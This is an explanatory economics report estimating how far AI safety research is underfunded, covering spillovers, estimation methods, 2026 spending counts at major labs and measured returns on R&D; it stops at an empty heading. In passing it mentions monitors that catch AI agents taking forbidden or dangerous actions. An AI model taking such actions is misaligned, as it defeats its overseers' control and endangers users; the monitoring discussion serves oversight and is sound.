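# Estimating how far AI safety research is underfunded relative to its social value

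## What it means for research to be underfunded

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) and monitoring (watching it in use). Capability research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems able to do more. AI companies, governments and charitable foundations pay for safety research, but its results also help many others. Other developers can adopt a published method for free, and members of the public may escape an accident they never hear about. Economists expect markets to supply too little of anything that also benefits people who don't pay for it. Estimates of the shortfall for AI safety research range from zero to several percent of GDP.

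### The optimum and the underfunding ratio

The underfunding ratio is the socially optimal level of spending divided by actual spending. A ratio of 3 means spending should triple, a ratio of 1 means it is already optimal, and a ratio below 1 means society spends too much.

Spending on research should rise until the last dollar brings society exactly one dollar of benefit. Let B(S) be the total social benefit of spending S. If each further dollar brings less benefit than the one before, the net gain B(S) − S is largest at the level S* where B′(S*) = 1. The underfunding ratio is S*/S, the optimal level of spending divided by the actual level.

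Calling research underfunded whenever another dollar would produce more than one dollar of social benefit assumes that the dollar would produce only one dollar of benefit elsewhere. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the general rule, which is to fund invention until its expected marginal social benefit equals that of the alternatives. If a government could get three dollars of benefit from another dollar spent on vaccines, it should require the same return from safety research.

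The slope B′ is the marginal return, the gain from the next dollar. The average return is total benefit divided by total spending. One field can have a higher average return than another but a lower marginal return. As a hypothetical example, two research fields each spend $30 million a year on $10 million projects, ranked from best to worst.

| Project | Benefit in field A ($ million) | Benefit in field B ($ million) |
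|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 18 |
| 3 (last one now funded) | 10 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 |

A high average return does not show that a field is underfunded. Field A returns $150 million on $30 million, an average of five to one, but its next project would return less than it cost, so its underfunding ratio is 1. Field B averages only 1.8 to one, but three more projects there would each return at least what they cost. Its optimal funding is $60 million, and its underfunding ratio is 2.

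Economist Matt Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* gives the usual reason for the gap between average and marginal returns: funders probably pick the most promising work first. Clancy adds that the marginal return is more informative but harder to measure. Arrow saw the same difficulty and thought planners could probably find no better guide than past average returns. In field A, following that guide would mean funding projects that return less than they cost.

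The ratio depends on how fast returns fall as spending grows, as well as on the current marginal return. Suppose the next dollar now brings four dollars of benefit. If each doubling of spending halves the marginal return, it falls to one dollar after two doublings, so the ratio is 4. If each doubling cuts the marginal return to a quarter, it reaches one dollar after one doubling, and the ratio is 2. If each doubling reduces it by only 29 percent, it takes four doublings, and the ratio is 16. In general, if the current marginal return is m and returns fall in proportion to S^(−η), where S is spending, the ratio is m^(1/η). Clancy finds no good evidence on how returns change over very large swings in funding, even for ordinary government research, where the data go back decades.

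### A method that rivals copy

A hypothetical example shows why actual and optimal spending differ. Researchers at an AI lab spend $10 million to find, and then publish, a monitoring method that detects when a model takes actions its users have forbidden. The lab has fewer incidents, which saves it $8 million in refunds, legal claims and lost customers. Three rivals copy the method and save $8 million each. People outside the industry, who would have borne the rest of the damage, avoid $28 million in losses. The total benefit is $60 million.

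The private return is what the funder gains per dollar spent, here 80 cents. The social return is what everyone together gains per dollar, here six dollars. The $52 million that goes to rivals and the public is a spillover, a benefit or cost of research that falls on someone other than its funder. Appropriability is the share of the research's value that the funder can capture, here 8/60, or about 13 percent. A lab that counts only its own gains would not start the project, even though it would leave society $50 million better off. The San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) describes the same gap in industrial research, where benefits to other firms raise the social return but not the private return. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points to harms that fall on third parties, which companies may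 have too little incentive to reduce.

The monitoring method is close to a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to withhold from people who do not pay. The lab could try to withhold the method, but Arrow explains why that tends to fail. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until she has it, and by then she has it without paying. Anyone who does buy it can reproduce it at almost no cost. Employees also take what they know with them when they change jobs, and using a method reveals part of it.

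If the lab succeeds anyway and keeps the method to itself, the total benefit drops from $60 million to $15 million, assuming the public's $28 million is divided evenly among the four labs' products. Stronger property rights give a lab more reason to look for safety methods, but fewer people then use the methods it finds.

Rivals also gain in a less visible way, because AI developers share a reputation. A lab that prevents a disaster protects its competitors' business along with its own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a similar situation among American nuclear operators after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They came to see one another as hostages, since one plant's failure could ruin the standing of all.

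Spillovers can also be harmful. If the monitoring method makes AI agents dependable enough to sell for riskier work, that work will cause some new harm, which has to be subtracted from the social return. The economist Pigou allowed for both cases, with too little investment where the marginal private product is below the marginal social product and too much where it is above.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) formalizes the argument for benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. A benchmark's producer captures a fraction α of the social value of a valid test, and because α is below 1, it invests less than the social optimum. The same algebra also gives the size of the shortfall. A lab stops spending when α times the social return on the last dollar equals one dollar, which means the social marginal return is 1/α. With α at 13 percent, that return is $7.50, and if marginal returns halve with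 each doubling of spending, the underfunding ratio is 7.5.

That figure holds only if every project has the same α and nobody else pays. Both assumptions are doubtful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a model provider may underinvest, while the competing firms that build on its model generally spend more than would maximise the industry's profit. Foundations and governments fill part of the gap, and some people at AI labs care about safety for its own sake. We can use theory to work out the probable direction of the error, but to estimate the ratio we have to count what everyone actually spends.

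### Nelson, Arrow and their critics

Two early papers in the economics of research made the general case. Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) dealt with basic research, which seeks understanding rather than a particular product. Albuquerque (2008) explains in *Apresentação*, the introduction to a Brazilian reprint, that Nelson's argument rests on spillovers from results that nobody can predict. A firm may be sure that an invention would have a large market and still be right not to pursue it, because given current science the expected costs exceed the expected revenue. The missing knowledge would help many firms, but no single firm has enough reason to pay for it. Nelson concluded that private firms alone would invest too little in basic research and that it called for deliberate public policy. He thought universities were the best place for it because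 they reward quick publication.

Arrow's paper gave three reasons for underinvestment in research. First, research is risky, and firms cannot insure themselves against failure because insurance would give researchers less reason to succeed. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, though imperfectly. Second, a firm struggles to charge everyone who benefits from its research. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists heat. The finding helps everyone who then uses the metal for that purpose, as well as an inventor who goes on to test chemically related metals. A patent law that charged them all would be impossibly complex. Third, a finding costs the same to produce however many firms use it, so any price high enough to reward the finder keeps some users away.

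Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results serve only as an input to more research. Much safety research is basic in this sense. A discovery about how language models store facts, for example, has no obvious buyer, and its value lies in tools that other people may build years later. Other safety research helps a developer sell a better product, such as a filter that stops a customer-service chatbot from insulting customers. A single underfunding ratio for the whole field averages over both kinds.

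Cato Unbound's *The Case against Public Science* (2013) objects that no empirical evidence shows that research needs any government money. The objection has some force, because the existence of spillovers doesn't determine the size of the shortfall. Firms that want to use their rivals' discoveries must employ people who understand them, which raises private research spending. Clancy interprets the evidence differently, noting that studies of national productivity tend to find large gains when government research budgets rise, as we would expect if valuable work had been going undone. This evidence applies only partly to AI safety, because productivity statistics don't capture the benefit of preventing an accident.

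In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of his 1959 paper but thought that "market failure" explains little by itself. Even when we know that firms do a job badly, finding out who would do it well requires studying universities, public laboratories and the terms on which they work. He also came to think that he and Arrow had treated uncertainty too neatly, because people who fund research often cannot imagine the path that events will take, let alone give it a probability. The curve B(S) is an expected value, so this doubt applies to every estimate of an optimum and is a good reason to report a range and show which assumptions make it wide.

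### Three routes to a number

One way to estimate underfunding is to apply the social returns of ordinary research and development, which economists have measured at several dollars per dollar spent, to safety research. This method requires a marginal social return, a private return to compare it with, and the rate at which returns fall as spending grows. Its weakest point is that it also requires a reason to think safety research resembles the research that economists measured.

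Another method is to compare the cost of research with the value of the harm it prevents. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) does this for human lives. The method requires the probability and size of the harm and a price for it. For deaths, the price is the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a risk that will kill one of them, the value is $10 million. The calculation also needs the mitigable risk, the part of the risk that spending could in principle remove, and the halving cost, the total spending that would remove half of that part. The halving cost matters most to the result but has the least data behind it, because nobody has observed one for AI risk.

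The remaining method is to judge directly what share of AI budgets should go to safety, without estimating the dollar value of the benefits. To take invented figures, if developers' research budgets totalled $100 billion and a panel of experts settled on 3 percent, optimal spending would be $3 billion. If actual spending were $1 billion, the ratio of optimal to actual spending would be 3. A model can replace the panel. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a planner who divides a lab's computing power among safety, capability and paying customers over a period of rapid AI progress. Both versions need an agreed definition of the budget, a view of how safety knowledge builds up, and an estimate of the value lost when capability work and customers receive less. Modelling choices that look minor can change the answer. In that paper, learning about safety depends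 on the share of computing power it receives and not on the amount, which favours an answer in percentages from the start.

The routes are most useful as checks on one another. If the ratio is 3 when estimated from measured returns and 300 when estimated from the value of lives, the case for the larger number depends almost entirely on catastrophic risk, and a reader who doubts that risk can discount the larger estimate.

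### Society, the lab and the donor

"Safety research is underfunded" can be a claim about society, about a particular lab, or about a donor's next gift. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim about society compares everyone's spending with everyone's benefit. The underfunding ratio measures this and nothing else.

A lab may spend exactly the amount that best serves its owners while society as a whole spends far too little. In the invented case, the lab does well for its shareholders by turning the project down. A lab may also spend less than would serve its owners. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects evidence that managers neglect rare disasters and that technology founders are unusually overconfident. Better information or a better board might correct that error, but neither would address the spillover.

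A donor cares about what changes because of the gift. Suppose each extra dollar of safety research produces three dollars of social benefit, and a lab responds to a $1 million grant by cutting its own safety budget by $600,000, which economists call crowding out. Safety research grows by only $400,000, so the grant produces $1.2 million of safety benefit instead of $3 million, plus the value of whatever the lab does with the money it saved. The effect of a gift also depends on the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much new money it can spend before its marginal return falls sharply. If too few people can supervise new researchers, next year's donations may mostly raise salaries, even if society ought to spend ten times as much within a decade. Conversely, a field with the right total funding can still neglect a topic on which a small grant would do a great deal of good. A donor will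 also compare safety research with other charities, and may therefore require a return well above one dollar per dollar given.

### The order of the estimate

The estimate concerns society's spending, and it draws on all three routes. The steps run as follows.

1. Count what everyone now spends on safety research. This is the bottom of the ratio.
2. Apply the measured returns on ordinary research, for a first approximation.
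3. Estimate how much of the value a developer captures, then adjust for competition between developers.
4. Put a value on the harm at stake.
5. Estimate how much of that harm additional research would prevent, and how quickly the gains fall as spending grows.
6. Subtract the side effects, including any help that safety research gives to capability research.
7. Find the level at which the last dollar still brings one dollar of net benefit, divide it by current spending, and state the optimum as a share of AI spending.

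## Counting what is spent on safety research now

Actual spending is the denominator of the underfunding ratio, so counting only half of it would double the ratio. Reasonable estimates of spending on AI safety research in 2026 could range from about $2 billion to $9 billion, partly because most AI companies' safety budgets have to be guessed and partly because people count different things.

### Which work qualifies

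Much of what AI companies do for safety is not research. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, runs a monitor that checks its AI agents' actions before they happen and stops dangerous ones. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion agent decisions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. Another system flags about 100,000 conversation records a week, and people review the 50 or so that rank highest. Designing such monitors is safety research, while running them is closer to an operating cost, but a company may well put both under "safety" in its accounts.

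The total also depends on which harms are counted. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), company president Daniela Amodei reports that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Fixing those flaws leaves less for AI-assisted attackers to exploit, so a broad count of safety spending might include this work. A count limited to research on AI systems themselves would exclude it as customer use of a product.

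Projects that make a model both safer and more capable are the hardest to classify. Two recent proposals for slowing AI development need a rule for such projects, because both would limit the computing power ("compute") that companies use for capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather label harmless work "capabilities" than let a company relabel capability work to escape a limit.

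Westover and Sheffield's rule makes sense for a speed limit, but it undercounts safety spending. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That would be a mistake in a count of money, since a theorist who uses almost no compute still draws a salary.

Larsen and Dean's proposal includes an invented disclosure that shows how much the answer can depend on definitions. Their imaginary company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability R&D, 4 percent for other R&D and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, which are programs that watch for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the other R&D is safety research, the company could truthfully report any of four figures for safety.

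| What counts as safety | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety R&D | All compute | 4% |
| Safety R&D | R&D compute | 6% |
| Safety R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety R&D and classifiers | R&D compute and classifiers | 11% |

An estimate of underfunding can use a broad or narrow definition of safety research, provided it uses the same one throughout. If an economist credits safety research with the accidents that classifiers prevent but leaves the cost of classifiers out of current spending, the estimate will overstate both the productivity of the research and the funding shortfall.

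### Money, people, compute or papers

Safety's measured share of research also depends on the unit. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, who cost $1 million each, and $10 billion of R&D compute. If it assigns 150 of the researchers and $600 million of the compute to safety, safety's share is 15% by headcount, 6% by compute and about 7% by combined spending. If the lab also publishes most of its safety results and keeps most of its capability results secret, counting papers would overstate safety's share of its results.

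| Unit | Safety | Whole lab | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| Researchers | 150 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Money | $0.75 billion | $11 billion | 7% |
| Compute | $0.6 billion | $10 billion | 6% |

An advocate for the lab could quote 30 percent and a critic 6 percent, and both would be right.

Papers are the easiest to count because databases list them. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that safety made up about 2 percent of AI papers published from 2017 to 2022. That figure covers research worldwide, most of it from universities, and predates most of the growth in spending. Counting papers also gives a short workshop paper the same weight as one that took a year of work and a data centre to produce.

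Headcounts measure research effort more directly than spending figures do. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked in technical safety research and 500 in related work such as policy. Counts like this depend on which organisations the author knows about and tend to miss people who work on safety only part of the time.

Headcounts also become a worse measure of research effort as AI takes over research tasks. IT之家 reported that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A safety team of the same size may now direct several times as much research as it did a year ago, and the extra spending is on compute.

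Outsiders can check compute more easily than most other inputs. Anthropic made this point when explaining why it tracks compute, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Larsen and Dean describe how an audit could work. A company would log every job on its chips, along with who ran it and for how long. It would convert different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into capability and other work, and estimate how much hardware stood idle. An independent auditor would then check the published shares.

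The underfunding ratio requires a dollar figure for current spending, because the benefits of research and the optimal level of spending are also measured in dollars. Other units are mainly useful for filling gaps where no company publishes a budget.

### Anthropic's July week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the best figure from inside a leading lab. From July 13 to July 20, 2026, about 6 percent of the company's AI R&D compute went to safety research. Safety research made up about 12 percent of the R&D work done by AI.

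Large training runs may explain the gap between the two shares. They use a lot of compute without an AI agent doing the work, and almost all of it counts as capability research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12 percent as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven work of any kind. Because the reports conflict on the 12 percent, the 6 percent is safer to use.

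Anthropic called its figures conservative, IT之家 reports, because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers. The company also said that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share of compute can support a larger share of the research effort.

The first omission could be large. If another 10 percent of R&D compute served both aims, and half of that counted as safety, Anthropic's share would rise from 6 to 11 percent. The question of how to divide such work comes up again when side effects are subtracted.

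The 6 percent figure may also overstate the industry's share. Anthropic classified its own work, at a time when its chief executive was publicly calling for slower AI development. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to check such numbers. The figure covers eight days, and a single large training run could shift it. Anthropic also presents itself as the safety-minded lab, so its rivals may well spend a smaller share.

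### What Anthropic's filing adds

Converting a share of compute into dollars requires knowing the total compute bill. Anthropic disclosed its bill in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended filing in November added the third quarter. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put that quarter's compute at nearly $10 billion. That was more than half of the quarter's revenue, which Nolan (2026) gives as $17 billion in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

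Anthropic will spend about $29 billion on compute in 2026 if its fourth-quarter spending matches the third quarter's. If its compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will spend about $14 billion in the fourth quarter and about $33 billion over the year. The lower annual total is the more cautious basis for an estimate.

At least 73 percent of the compute spending in the filing goes to uses other than serving paying customers. On a $29 billion bill, that is about $21 billion. If all of it were R&D and the July week were typical, Anthropic's safety compute would cost about $1.3 billion in 2026. R&D spending is probably lower, because the $21 billion can include free accounts and the company's own office work. If only half the total bill were R&D, safety compute would cost about $0.9 billion.

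Six percent of the computing may account for more or less than 6 percent of the bill, depending on which chips the safety teams used, because compute prices vary by contract. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts.

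Even on the lower estimate, a total that leaves out compute inside the labs misses most of the money spent on safety research. At $300,000 each, the 1,100 people in McAleese's count would cost $330 million a year, little more than a third of the lower estimate for one company's compute. This differs from the usual picture of the field as a few hundred people who depend on charitable grants.

### Governments and foundations

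Public spending is small by comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds research on their risks, has had a budget of about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had about $10 million. Governments also pay for safety research through ordinary university grants, which are harder to find because few are labeled as safety research.

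Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest long-standing funder among foundations. Early in 2025 it offered $40 million in one call for proposals on technical safety. Smaller funds and individual donors also contribute, often to the same organisations.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could eventually outspend them all. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, but this covers health research as well as making society resilient to AI. A count for 2026 should include only the part that reaches safety researchers that year.

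Critics of the AI safety movement have mapped its funding, which comes to nearly $3 billion. Movement funding can pay for advocacy, policy work, journalism and recruitment, so this total doesn't measure a year's spending on safety research, even though it sounds like a plausible figure for that. To estimate current research spending from the map, a reader would have to subtract those activities, any grants from earlier years, and any money counted both at the foundation and at the group it paid, then add what labs spend on compute for their own safety teams. The map can still be used to trace who influences whom, which is what its makers care about.

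### Common errors

Research money is easy to double count because it often passes through several organizations. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a smaller grantmaker, which passes $8 million to a university. Adding up what all three report gives as much as $26 million, although the foundation gave only $10 million. Joint funds cause the same problem. The UK institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million from government, companies and charities, so one grant can appear in the accounts of the institute, a corporate donor and the university that received it. Counting money only where researchers finally spend it avoids double counting.

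Double counting can also inflate the denominator. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which bought the chips. Adding the labs' rental bills to the cloud companies' investment counts the same chips twice.

Counting pledges as spending causes larger errors. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had then secured, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported the following year that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that amount. An analyst who had counted the promise as spending would have overstated the field's funding.

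Rijo reports that Anthropic took a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter for a programme that matches donations. No cash left the company, and the charge doesn't show how much will go to safety research. The same is true of Anthropic's gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, mentions among the company's costly commitments. Safety researchers may eventually receive some of that wealth, and it should be counted in the years when they spend it.

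Long contracts can distort the denominator of the safety share. Anthropic has signed compute commitments worth about $895.4 billion, which Rijo describes as covering the next two decades. Spread evenly over twenty years, they come to about $45 billion a year. Dividing one year of safety spending by the full sum would make the safety share look about twenty times too small. The sum also changes quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion a few days before the amended filing.

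A subtler problem is that companies can mislabel their spending. A company that calls its customer-service filter "AI safety" may be improving a product without addressing serious harm. A company can also leave out a real safety project by recording it under product engineering because that team did the work. It helps to classify work by what it produces. Developing a new way to detect deception in models is research, whoever pays for it, but running an existing filter is not.

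### Low, middle and high totals for 2026

The largest unknown is what OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI spend on safety. An estimate has to start from their compute. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Adding Anthropic's $29 billion gives $79 billion. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together had about as much compute as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. At similar prices, the five labs' compute would cost about $160 billion.

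If 60 percent of the five labs' compute spending goes to R&D, their R&D compute costs about $96 billion. Anthropic accounts for $14 billion to $21 billion of that, which leaves roughly $80 billion for the other four. Those four would spend $0.4 billion on safety compute at a share of 0.5 percent, $1.6 billion at 2 percent, and $4.8 billion at Anthropic's 6 percent. All three safety shares are assumptions.

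For Anthropic, the low and middle figures apply 6 percent to the two estimates of its R&D compute. The high figure raises the share to 12 percent to allow for classifiers and work that serves both aims. Staff costs assume 300, 600 or 1,400 safety researchers at the five labs, at $700,000 each including stock. The government and foundation figures start from the budgets already described and include an allowance for grants that are harder to trace. Money that foundations give to independent research groups counts only under foundations.

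| Spending on safety research, 2026 ($ billion) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Compute at the other four labs | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Safety staff at the five labs | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Governments | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Foundations and other donors | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **1.7** | **3.7** | **9.2** |

Compute at the other four labs accounts for more than half of the difference between the low and high totals. If each of them published the audited percentage of its compute that goes to safety research, the range would shrink more than it would after years of tracking grants. The lab rows omit Chinese developers, so even the high total is not a global figure.

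The percentage depends far more on the choice of denominator than on the choice of total. One denominator is AI R&D, which comes to roughly $120 billion, counting the five labs' R&D compute and about $25 billion for staff. A broader one is all AI investment. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 percent of US GDP and almost 1 percent of world product. Those proportions imply a US GDP of about $33 trillion and are consistent with a world product of $115 trillion.

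| Safety research as a share of | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI R&D at the five labs ($120 billion) | 1.4% | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| Investment in AI chips and data centres ($1 trillion) | 0.17% | 0.37% | 0.92% |
| US GDP ($33 trillion) | 0.005% | 0.011% | 0.028% |
| World product ($115 trillion) | 0.0015% | 0.003% | 0.008% |

Each denominator suits a different question. The share of AI R&D describes how developers divide their research effort, and most proposals for a minimum share use something like it. The share of AI investment compares safety research with all investment in AI, including data centres that only serve customers. The share of GDP is the right measure for judging what a society can afford, or for comparing safety research with health care or defence. The same $3.7 billion can appear as "3 percent" in one article and "0.003 percent" in another, depending on the denominator.

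These shares also go out of date quickly, so totals from 2024 or 2025 are a poor guide to 2026. Josh You finds compute spending growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A lab that holds its safety share steady therefore multiplies its safety budget each year, so a foundation that gives the same amount every year soon funds a much smaller part of the field.

The remaining uncertainty greatly affects the underfunding ratio. If the optimum were a hypothetical $10 billion a year, the ratio would be 5.9 with the low total, 2.7 with the middle one and 1.1 with the high one. A consistent definition would remove part of that spread, because anyone who counts classifiers and dual-purpose work as current spending must also include them in the optimum.

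## Applying measured returns on ordinary R&D

Economists have measured the returns on ordinary research and development (R&D) since the 1950s. The quickest way to estimate optimal spending on safety research is to use their results and assume that safety research benefits outsiders about as much as other research does. This method requires a multiplier, the optimal level of spending divided by the level companies choose for commercial reasons.

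### Shared knowledge and stolen customers

Companies can learn from the research of others that use similar technology, but they may lose customers to others that sell similar products. The lost sales aren't a loss to society, because another company gains them. An estimate of the social return that combines the two effects will therefore be wrong.

*Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the effects by using the fact that companies with similar technology often don't compete with each other. Suppose a phone maker and a medical device maker both hold patents on memory chips. If the phone maker does more research, the device maker can learn from it without losing any sales. A rival phone maker that uses different technology loses sales and learns little.

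The economists measure closeness in technology by comparing how two companies' patents divide among 426 patent classes. Scores range from 0 for companies with no class in common to 1 for companies with the same mix. Closeness in product markets is measured the same way, using sales by industry instead of patents. For each company, the economists then add up all other companies' accumulated R&D, weighted by closeness in technology. Another company with $100 million of R&D and a score of 0.6 adds $60 million to the pool of knowledge the company can learn from. They measure rivals' research with a separate pool, weighted by closeness in product markets.

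These pools alone can't show cause and effect, because when a technology becomes promising, every company that uses it does more research and becomes more valuable, even if none learns from the others. Tax changes offer a way around this problem. American states and the federal government have changed their research tax credits at different times. When a state raises its credit, a company with laboratories there has a reason, unrelated to the prospects of its technology, to do more research. If its technological neighbours then become more productive, its research probably helped them.

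Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 American companies and data up to 2015, compared with 705 companies and data up to 2001 in the original. When they used the tax changes, the estimated effect of neighbours' research on a company's market value fell by two-thirds, so shared booms may explain much of the simple correlation. The effect on productivity, which determines the social return, did not fall.

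In the new data, a company's output rises by 0.015 percent when its own stock of R&D grows by 1 percent, and by 0.231 percent when its neighbours' stock does. Its market value falls by 0.086 percent when its rivals' stock grows by 1 percent. The median company has $2.345 of annual sales for each dollar of R&D stock, which gives these returns:

- Social return: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 percent a year
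- Private return: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6 percent a year

The 0.5 reflects an assumption that half of the value rivals lose comes from lower output and half from lower prices. The social return is about four times the private return. The 2013 study found a similar social return, 55.0 percent, but a higher private return, 20.7 percent, so the ratio was 2.7.

Of the 13.6 percent private return, only 3.5 points come from the company's own higher productivity. The other 10.1 points are business taken from rivals, which is not new value. Safety research can bring in business the same way. If a lab pays for a safety certificate that attracts customers without making its product safer, it earns a private return while society gains nothing.

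The formulas treat all companies as equally large and equally connected. Bloom and colleagues found that small companies produce lower social returns because they work in technological niches. The largest AI labs, by contrast, use very similar technology and sell very similar products, so they may share much more knowledge and take many more customers from one another than the average American company does.

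### Growth divided by research

Another method starts from the growth of the whole economy. It doesn't need to measure how close companies are, because national output already includes the gains from what they learn from each other, and sales that one company takes from another cancel out in the total. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) uses this method to derive a formula for the ratio of optimal to actual R&D.

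Suppose a country spends a share s of its output on R&D, and its productivity grows at a rate g each year. A 1 percent rise in research effort raises the flow of new ideas by λ percent, where λ is below 1 when research teams duplicate one another's work.

1. Raising R&D by 1 percent costs 1 percent of s. It adds λ percent of g to output, so each extra dollar of R&D raises annual output by λg/s dollars.
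2. Finding an idea today also saves society from paying for it next year, when research will cost more. This adds (1 − λ) times the growth rate of output, which we can call n.
3. R&D should expand until its total return equals r, the return on other investments. The optimal share is therefore s* = λg / (r − (1 − λ)n).
4. Dividing by the actual share gives s*/s = (λg/s) / (r − (1 − λ)n).

For example, suppose R&D is 2.5 percent of output, productivity grows 1.2 percent a year, output grows 3 percent a year, λ is 0.6 and r is 7 percent. An extra dollar of R&D raises output by 0.6 × 0.012 / 0.025, or about 29 cents a year. The optimal R&D share is 12.4 percent of output, about five times the actual share. Leaving out the saving in step 2 lowers the ratio of the optimal share to the actual share to 4.1.

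Studies of industries' productivity estimate λg/s directly, so Jones and Williams did not need to guess λ. The average estimate is about 28 percent when the studies count only benefits within an industry. Dividing 28 or 30 percent by 7 percent, the historical return on the stock market, gives a ratio of about 4. Jones and Williams call this conservative because it ignores step 2 and any benefits to other industries. Studies that also count benefits to the industries that buy the improved products find returns of nearly 100 percent, which would make the ratio about 14. If society required a return of 14 percent instead of 7, the lower estimate would give a ratio of 2.

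The formula assumes that returns fall quickly as R&D grows. In the model, long-run growth does not depend on the share of output that goes to research, so doubling the share halves the return in step 1. The paper covers applied research by profit-seeking companies, not basic science.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, reach a higher figure with even simpler arithmetic. They imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves one year's R&D, but every later improvement arrives a year late, so income is lower by one year's growth in every future year. If x/y is R&D as a share of output and g is now the growth of income per person, the benefit per dollar is:

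(g/r) / (x/y) = (0.018/0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

A dollar of R&D therefore produces $13.30 of benefit on average. Both formulas divide growth by research spending and then by an interest rate. Raising the interest rate from 5 to 7 percent lowers the $13.30 to $9.50. Most of the remaining gap exists because Jones and Summers attribute all growth in income per person to R&D.

Jones and Summers test that assumption by changing it. If R&D takes ten years to pay off, the benefit falls to $8.10 per dollar. If new ideas are useful only once companies build them into machines and buildings, that investment is also a cost of innovation, and the benefit falls to between $4.00 and $5.30. In a European survey, companies said that formal R&D made up only 55 percent of what they spent on innovation. But official statistics probably understate improvements in product quality, and correcting for this could raise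 the benefit to more than $20. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative average.

An optimum requires the marginal return, which can be much lower than the average. Their marginal return equals the average multiplied by this factor:

σ / (1 + (σ − θ)(g/r))

Here σ is the percentage by which discoveries rise when research effort rises by 1 percent, and θ measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier. Given observed growth, choosing θ determines σ. If past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, θ is 0, σ is 0.9 and the factor is 0.68, which lowers $13.30 to $9.00. If past discoveries help a great deal (θ = 0.75), adding researchers must help very little, and the marginal benefit is $3.70. Applying the factor of 0.68 to the $4.00 figure, which includes all investment in machines and buildings, gives $2.70.

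### Government research

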